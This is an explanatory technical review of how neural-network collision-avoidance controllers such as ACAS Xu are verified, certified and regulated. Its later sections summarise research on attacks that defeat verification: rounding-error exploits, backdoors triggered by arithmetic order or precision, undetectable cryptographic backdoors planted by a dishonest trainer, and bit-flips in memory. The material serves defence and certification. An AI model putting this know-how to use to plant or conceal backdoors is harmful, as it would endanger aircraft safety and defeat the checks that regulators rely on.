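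This assumes that the attacker can fly the chosen encounter precisely. If the failure requires an approach angle within a band 0.1 degrees wide, and the attacker can hold the angle only to within 1 degree either way, about one attempt in 20 succeeds. This probability depends on the attacker's skill, not on how often such encounters occur in normal traffic.

### Worst-case networks in a random world

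The method of Sydney Katz and colleagues assumes the worst case for the network's behavior but models the aircraft's motion as random. It requires a verifier, a division of the state space into small cells, and a probability for each way the aircraft might move.

The verifier, which in their tests was ReluVal, works out which advisories the network could give somewhere in each cell. Often there is only one. If there are several, the method assumes that the network always gives the most dangerous of them, even if it gives that advisory only in one corner of the cell. Let $A_c$ be the set of possible advisories in cell $c$, $p_i$ the probability that the aircraft move in the $i$-th possible way, and $C_i(a)$ the cells they could then reach after advisory $a$. The bound on the probability of a collision is

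$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(a)} P(c').$$

Collision cells have $P = 1$, and the program works backwards from them. It takes the worst case twice, over the advisory and over the cell that the aircraft reach. The sum between these two steps is an average over chance outcomes.

Katz and her co-authors explain this with an agent that crosses slippery ground near a pit. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. Suppose the worst cells above, to the right, below and to the left have probabilities of 0.02, 0.30, 0.10 and 0 of leading to the pit. Moving up then gives

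$$0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times (0.30 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.054,$$

while moving right gives 0.222. If the network might choose either move somewhere in the cell, the bound is 0.222. If the program splits the cell and the verifier proves that the network always moves up in one half, the bound for that half drops to 0.054.

Splitting every cell this finely would take too long, so the program splits only the cells in which the network could give more than one advisory. It starts with one cell that covers the whole input space. Before calling the verifier on a cell, it runs the network at the cell's corners. If the corners disagree, the cell has to be split, and the pattern of disagreement suggests in which direction. On the full problem, this step took about 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

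During the backward calculation, the program also splits cells whose possible successors have very different collision probabilities. A smaller test, in which the intruder descended at a constant 90 feet per second, showed how much this matters:

| Which cells the program splits | Cells | Time | Bound, 40 s before loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with several possible advisories | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
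| Also those whose successors differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also those where the choice of advisory changes the result by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

A bound of 1.0 is correct but useless, because every probability is at most 1. The networks and the laws of motion were the same in every row, so the whole improvement came from the finer cells.

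### What the 6% bound means

The full test used small networks for vertical advisories, loosely based on ACAS X. Each has four continuous inputs, 125 hidden units and nine possible advisories. The intruder accelerates up at $g/8$, down at $g/8$ or not at all, with equal probability each second. The ownship responds one second late and sometimes the wrong way.

After about ten days of computing on nine processor cores, the method proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

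The failure rate of one in 17 is a bound for the worst starting state, not an average. In that state, both aircraft are descending steeply, with the intruder about 660 feet below. Much of the remaining risk comes from the pessimistic model of the pilot. When Katz and her co-authors evaluated the original lookup table under the same model, its collision probabilities were only slightly lower, so replacing the network with the table would reduce the risk only slightly. The table's figures are estimates, not guarantees, because the calculation interpolates between grid points.

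The bound holds for every start, so nobody has to estimate how often each encounter occurs. It also covers an opponent who chooses the starting positions and speeds, as long as everything after that is random. It doesn't cover an intruder who keeps choosing how to move during the encounter. In this model, the chance that an intruder accelerates upwards for 20 seconds in a row is one in 3.5 billion, but a hostile pilot can do it deliberately.

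The model also gives some ordinary behaviour too low a probability. A pilot who starts a steady climb may well accelerate upwards for ten seconds, but the model gives this a probability of one in 59,000 because it draws each second's acceleration independently. Real pilots usually finish a manoeuvre once they have started it. A better model would include the intruder's current manoeuvre as a variable, but each extra variable increases the number of cells.

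The formula could also treat the intruder as an adversary by taking the maximum over its accelerations instead of the average, which would leave only the ownship's responses to chance. The bound would be higher, but it would cover a hostile pilot without assuming that the ownship's pilot errs every second. That seems to suit collision avoidance better than a fully worst-case or fully probabilistic analysis, since the two pilots have opposite aims.

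In the worst case, the method's computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Katz and her co-authors say it will not scale well to camera images. It did help them debug, as early runs exposed a mistake in how they had set the bounds when generating the networks' policy.

### Newer probabilistic guarantees

Some recent methods use no verifier. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reviews safety certificate functions, which assign each state a number that shows whether it is safe. One way to check a function learned by a neural network is to treat the function and controller as a black box, run them from random starting states, and infer a limit on the failure rate. According to the review, such a guarantee need not account for the worst case.

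An engineer needs about 690 runs without a failure to claim, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 1% of runs fail. To claim a failure rate of at most one in a billion with the same confidence, the engineer needs about 7 billion runs without a failure. These figures don't depend on the size of the network, which is the main attraction of the approach.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification partly on the grounds that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons and requires access to the weights, which an outside inspector may not have. The point about access is stronger, because the NP-completeness of verification does not imply any particular limit on network size.

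Other methods combine proofs and statistics. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a probability distribution over a network's inputs and calculates a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. The program looks for input regions where every output is safe and regions where every output is unsafe. If safe regions hold 97% of the probability, unsafe regions hold 1%, and the program leaves the remaining 2% undecided, the true probability of a safe output is between 97% and 99%. The program uses samples to find the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and works first on the regions that most affect the result.

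*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) studies a car that steers by camera. It uses a network verifier to check whether the car stays in its lane for a given number of steps from each of 2,000 randomly drawn starting states. A statistical bound then extends the result to untested starting states. If all 2,000 passed, for example, an engineer could be 95% confident that at least 99.85% of starts from the same distribution are safe.

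All these guarantees assume a particular distribution, so they no longer apply if an attacker can choose the start or make rare inputs common. Kumar and colleagues' approach, described in the last section, avoids this problem because the controller itself adds the randomness, and an attacker cannot change its distribution.

### Law and standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, separates accidents from attacks. One paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The next requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their behaviour, and names adversarial examples among the attacks to address. The article sets no numerical limit for either and doesn't require a formal proof.

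The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Neither date is a compliance deadline for a collision avoidance system, because the Act does not impose Article 15 on aircraft directly. The Act applies to aviation through its Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, as the European aviation safety agency explains in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026). That amendment requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. Manufacturers will then have to follow those rules.

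EASA is still preparing the rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. A second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not law, gives more technical detail. Issue 02 (March 2024) has separate objectives for noise and for harsher conditions. Under the stability objective, the manufacturer should verify that ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise do not upset the network anywhere in its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The size of the fluctuations should be representative of those conditions, which rules out a robustness radius chosen only because it is a round number on the scaled inputs.

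The robustness objective in EASA's Concept Paper covers "adverse conditions", which include snow, fog, inputs from outside the intended conditions, and "adversarial" test cases. EASA defines adversarial cases as those that do not follow from the requirements but may affect the system's behaviour. EASA does not mention an attacker in this definition, so it could include accidents. The Concept Paper covers information security in a separate part.

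EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but says they currently appear limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using them as an adversary would, to search for inputs that defeat the network, and then adding those inputs to the training data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes similar limits and cites a comparison of verifiers for collision avoidance that found no tool both complete and scalable. The 2025 competition results for the small ACAS Xu networks look better, but those proofs also covered only chosen input regions.

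The Concept Paper also asks for a statistical guarantee, called a generalisation bound, that limits how much worse the network may perform in service than in development. One classic version is

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures the complexity of the type of network, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. EASA observes that such bounds are often too large to be useful unless the manufacturer has an unreasonable amount of data. A rough calculation for ACAS Xu agrees. If $d$ is 13,000, about the number of weights in one network, bringing the gap below one percentage point takes about 1.6 billion examples, more than 13 times the number of grid points in the lookup table. Manufacturers can get tighter bounds from a large separate test set, as EASA points out.

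Proposed Issue 03, which EASA opened for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. The comment period ended on 12 August.

The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to choose and use formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. The difference between attack and natural variation matters when engineers set the limits of such a proof, but it does not affect the proof itself.

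Aviation is also preparing its own process standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, has worked on AI since 2019. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, once gave a target of the end of 2025, but slides that SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) presented in August 2025 moved it to June 2026. A consultation on the draft ran from that August to mid-September. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development.

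The committee has assigned attacks to a separate report on information security for AI-based aviation systems, which EUROCAE lists as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. But a false position signal is both a security problem and an input to the network, so engineers who use ED-324 will need the security report's limits on what an attacker can do before they can choose the right input region.

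## What the proof assumes about the network and its hardware

Choosing an input region deals with attackers who send the network false or dangerous inputs, but other attackers may tamper with the network itself or the computer that runs it. A proof about $f$ holds on board only if the aircraft runs the weights that the verifier checked, its computer does arithmetic the way the proof assumes, the verifier has no bugs, and the surrounding software uses the network correctly. Outside the verified region, the manufacturer also has to trust whoever trained the network.

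The surrounding software can cause serious errors without affecting any proof. If a programmer made it choose the highest score instead of the lowest, the aircraft would follow the worst advisory every time. The software also rescales the inputs and selects one of the 45 networks, so a wrong constant or index could be just as harmful. Unlike the weights, this code can be read and tested in the usual way.

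### Rounding errors in the verifier

Most computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. The same sum reordered as $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1.

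A verifier can avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, but Katz and colleagues note that this is usually at least ten times slower. They used 64-bit floating point in Reluplex and measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps of its equation solver. If the error exceeded $10^{-6}$, the program rebuilt its equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. They say that this safeguard increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

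Rounding has produced wrong results. When Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on property 2, they left out two ACAS Xu networks because Reluplex had reported false counterexamples for them. According to them, neither network violates the property. If they are right, at most 34 of the 36 networks violate it, and at least one of the 35 violations that Katz and colleagues reported was false.

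An engineer can expose a false counterexample by running the network once. No such quick test exists for a false proof, so false proofs are more dangerous. ReluVal's outward rounding is meant to prevent them.

### Rounding errors in the network

A correct proof about exact arithmetic may not apply to the deployed network, because that network also rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) tested whether an attacker could exploit the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic. Jia and Rinard trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs, and checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened them until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched within the proven region for an altered image that the running network would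 misclassify.

They repeated this for five common ways of computing the network's layers, which made 320 cases. The search succeeded in 82 of them, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. Winograd convolution, a fast method with the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the successes.

Darkening the images mattered because rounding can change a decision only when the top two scores are almost equal. Rounding can therefore violate property 3 only in encounters where the score for "clear of conflict" is within rounding error of the score for the best turn. Such encounters are probably very rare, and the next second's measurements would usually end the tie. But the property is supposed to hold without exception, and an attacker can search for encounters that violate it.

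Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 is not a safe fix, because nothing guarantees that the rounding error is smaller than this margin, especially if an attacker supplied the network. A looser verifier helped with the networks they had trained themselves. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for the darkened images. They then succeeded in building a network that made CROWN produce a false proof.

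Rounding can also break a mathematical property that a verifier relies on. The activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. A verifier that uses SoftSign's value at the largest input as an upper bound could then be wrong. ReLU avoids this problem because choosing the larger of $x$ and 0 requires no rounding.

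### Networks that change when deployed

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network could give. To test for practical soundness, they added backdoors to a network that reads digits. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose. The computer's arithmetic triggered these backdoors, whatever the image. One type depended on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and three depended on the order in which it added numbers. When a backdoor was active, the network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%.

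Szász and colleagues ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers on the networks in ten configurations, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. A verifier passed only if it did not report the network as robust on any of 100 test images.

| Trigger | Environments that activated it | Verifier configurations that passed |
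|---|---|---|
| Precision | All with the chosen precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Changing the batch size alone could activate a backdoor. With one library on a graphics processor, the first order-dependent network scored 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

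The verifiers failed because each adds up its bounds in one particular order. Rounding outwards ensures that the bounds contain the exact sum, but a computer that adds the same numbers in another order may get a result outside them. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are reliable if the verifier uses exactly the same order and rounding as the deployed computer. They attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck.

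The attacker in this study supplies the network and knows a good deal about the computer that will run it. Honest training is unlikely to produce a network like the attacker's by accident. The problem is easier to solve for avionics than for a cloud server, because an aircraft can run a small network's operations in a fixed order on a fixed processor. The manufacturer would have to repeat the analysis whenever a new compiler or processor changed the arithmetic.

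### Backdoors in the weights

More conventional backdoors respond to particular inputs. Suppose a manufacturer pays an outside company to train its network, and the company wants to control the advisories later. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a company can plant a backdoor that is extremely hard to detect. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get the output it wants by slightly changing any input.

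The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, the cryptographic method for proving who sent a message. Without the key, a tester who can run both the original and the altered model cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. The second construction covers only certain simple models, including one based on ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Even someone who inspects all the weights and training data cannot feasibly detect the alteration, because the dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

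These results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions and apply to detection methods that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if a training method normally produces perfectly robust networks and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in it, there can be a network in which every input has an adversarial example but which no efficient method can tell from a robust one.

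A sound verifier would still not approve the backdoored network, because the property is false there. But if a fast one could prove the honest networks robust, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore usually fail on the honest networks too, so a timeout doesn't indicate whether a backdoor exists. A slow, complete verifier can still find the answer. For networks as small as those for ACAS Xu, the best tools often need only seconds.

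An input-output proof rules out a backdoor if the backdoor's trigger lies in the verified region and its effect is a forbidden output. The manufacturer doesn't need to know the trigger or trust the company that trained the network. Property 3, for example, rules out any backdoor that produces "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,600 feet away and the other inputs are also in the verified region. It would not rule out the same backdoor with a trigger at 2,500 feet. It also would not rule out a backdoor at 1,600 feet that replaced a left turn with a right turn, because property 3 allows either. The ten properties leave most of the input space uncovered, and a dishonest trainer could place triggers there.

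A weaker attacker might control only some of the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think existing statistical tests would probably detect backdoors planted that way, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that these backdoors lack cryptographic protection.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to remove or prevent backdoors without detecting them:

- The customer could train the network a little further, but their signature-based backdoors can survive this.
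- The training company could prove that it followed the agreed procedure with honest random numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it helps only if the customer already knows which procedure to ask for.
- The system could add random noise to each input, as in policy smoothing. This requires a limit on how far the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance may be able to design around it.

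### Bits that flip in memory

Weights can also change after the manufacturer has checked them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip until electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring part, which the program may not have permission to write to. Cosmic radiation can flip bits too, more often at flight altitude than on the ground.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on how the computer stores the weights. In 32-bit floating point, flipping one bit of the exponent can turn 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Many embedded systems instead use quantized weights, which are small integers multiplied by a fixed step size. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight can turn 85 into −43. The new weight may still change a decision, but it stays within the 8-bit range.

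Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present BFAVerifier, which includes this attacker in the property. If $\rho$ is a set of flips that the attacker can cause and $f_\rho$ is the network after those flips, the requirement is

$$f_\rho(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every permitted } \rho.$$

By default, the attacker may alter one weight or bias. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that the most common tools typically flip only one bit, although one well-chosen flip is often enough to mislead a quantized network. Their threat model excludes attackers who can write to memory directly.

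The obvious method is to verify a separate network for each possible flip. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 weights and biases, so with 8 bits each there are roughly 106,000 single flips to check, and about 5.7 billion pairs of flips. BFAVerifier instead replaces an exact weight with an interval that contains all its possible values after an attack, then bounds the output for all those values together. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the interval. As a last resort, it passes an exact version of the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

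Zhang and colleagues tested quantized networks for handwritten digits and ACAS Xu. The networks had 30 to 5,120 hidden units and weights of 4 to 8 bits, and the attacks flipped 1 to 4 bits. The interval method was up to 30 times faster than checking each flip separately, and it proved a similar number of cases. BFAVerifier showed that no attack could succeed against most of the ordinary networks tested. Its exact step relies on Gurobi, as MIPVerify does, so it may be vulnerable to rounding errors.

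A simpler protection is error-correcting memory, which repairs most single-bit errors but requires extra memory. The 45 original networks are also small enough for the onboard computer to check them regularly against a stored checksum. This would catch a lasting change to the weights, including the accidental installation of the wrong file, but the network might give a wrong advisory before the check detects the change.

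### Certificates and matching arithmetic

A proof certificate lets engineers use a verifier's result without trusting the verifier. The toy network from ReluVal computes $x + 2y$ when $x$ is between 4 and 6 and $y$ is between 1 and 5. To certify that the output never exceeds 20, the verifier only has to supply the multipliers 1 and 2. A small checking program multiplies $x \le 6$ by 1 and $y \le 5$ by 2, adds them, and finds that $x + 2y \le 16$. If a bug makes the verifier supply the wrong multipliers, the check fails.

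For a larger network, the certificate needs a list of multipliers for every case the verifier considered separately. On property 1, Reluplex split cases about 37,000 times per network on average, so a certificate could contain millions of numbers. Katz and colleagues mentioned checkable proofs as future work in 2017, and Reluplex's successor, Marabou, can now produce them. Certificates would expose false proofs like those two tools gave in the 2025 competition. The checker doesn't have to repeat the search, so it can use exact fractions without too much computation. However, the certificate still describes the exact function, so it does not cover rounding on the onboard computer.

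To cover that as well, the proof has to account for the arithmetic the deployed network uses. Jia and Rinard consider exact calculation in both the verifier and the network, but they know of no deep learning library that supports exact networks, which would probably be slow. A verifier could instead allow for the largest possible rounding error, which takes less computation, but the proof would then apply to only one way of running the network. Verifying the program code directly would follow the real arithmetic most closely, though *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes mixed results from earlier attempts. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for proofs that limit how steeply a network's output can change.

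A standard result in numerical analysis may be enough to account for rounding error in small networks. Whatever the order of the additions, the rounding error of a sum is at most roughly the number of terms, times the relative error of one operation, times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For an ACAS Xu unit with 50 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, this is about three millionths of the sum of absolute values. A verifier could widen the bounds of every unit by this amount. The order-dependent backdoors would then fail the check, because they add numbers so large that the allowance would exceed the result. The bounds would be slightly looser, and the method does not cover shortcuts such as Winograd convolution, which change the calculation itself.

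Another option is to restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. Every exact result is then a multiple of some known step, so if the rounding error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Jia and Rinard point out that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

### Running the network on every input

If the system rounds its inputs to a grid, as in Bak and Tran's quantized version of ACAS Xu, engineers can run the network on every grid point in a region, using the actual software and processor. This test covers rounding in the network's arithmetic, programming mistakes and any backdoor triggered by one of those points, without a verifier. It guarantees the same outputs in later runs only if the hardware always adds numbers in the same order, and it can't protect against bits that flip afterwards.

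The time needed to test every grid point depends on the size of the region and the spacing of the grid. With steps of 10 feet, 0.1 degrees and 10 feet per second, the region of property 3 has about 26 million points. At 100,000 runs per second, testing them would take less than five minutes. The full input space of one network has about $10^{15}$ points at the same spacing, which would take 330 years. A coarser grid reduces the time but makes the controller less precise. The deployed system also has to round its inputs in the same way.

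### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates. In the simplest design, it compares each input with the verified region and switches to a simpler, trusted backup controller when the input lies outside. This keeps the network from acting where no proof applies, but with regions as small as those of the ten ACAS Xu properties, the backup would be in control almost all the time. The backup also needs its own safety case. The lookup table is an obvious candidate, but keeping it on board would cancel the memory savings from using the networks. Frequent switching could also cause problems, such as a left turn followed by a right turn.

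A monitor can also check the output. For property 3, a few comparisons can detect when the intruder is close and head-on and the network's output is "clear of conflict". The monitor could then select the turn with the best score. This would enforce the rule even after a bit flip or a rounding error, so compliance would no longer depend on the proof. But if a fault has corrupted all five scores, the monitor may select the wrong turn. A control envelope like those of Teuber and colleagues would allow a stronger check. To survive faults in the network's computer, the monitor would need to run on separate hardware, which adds weight and certification work. Even then, it would not detect a false position report if it relied on the same sensors.
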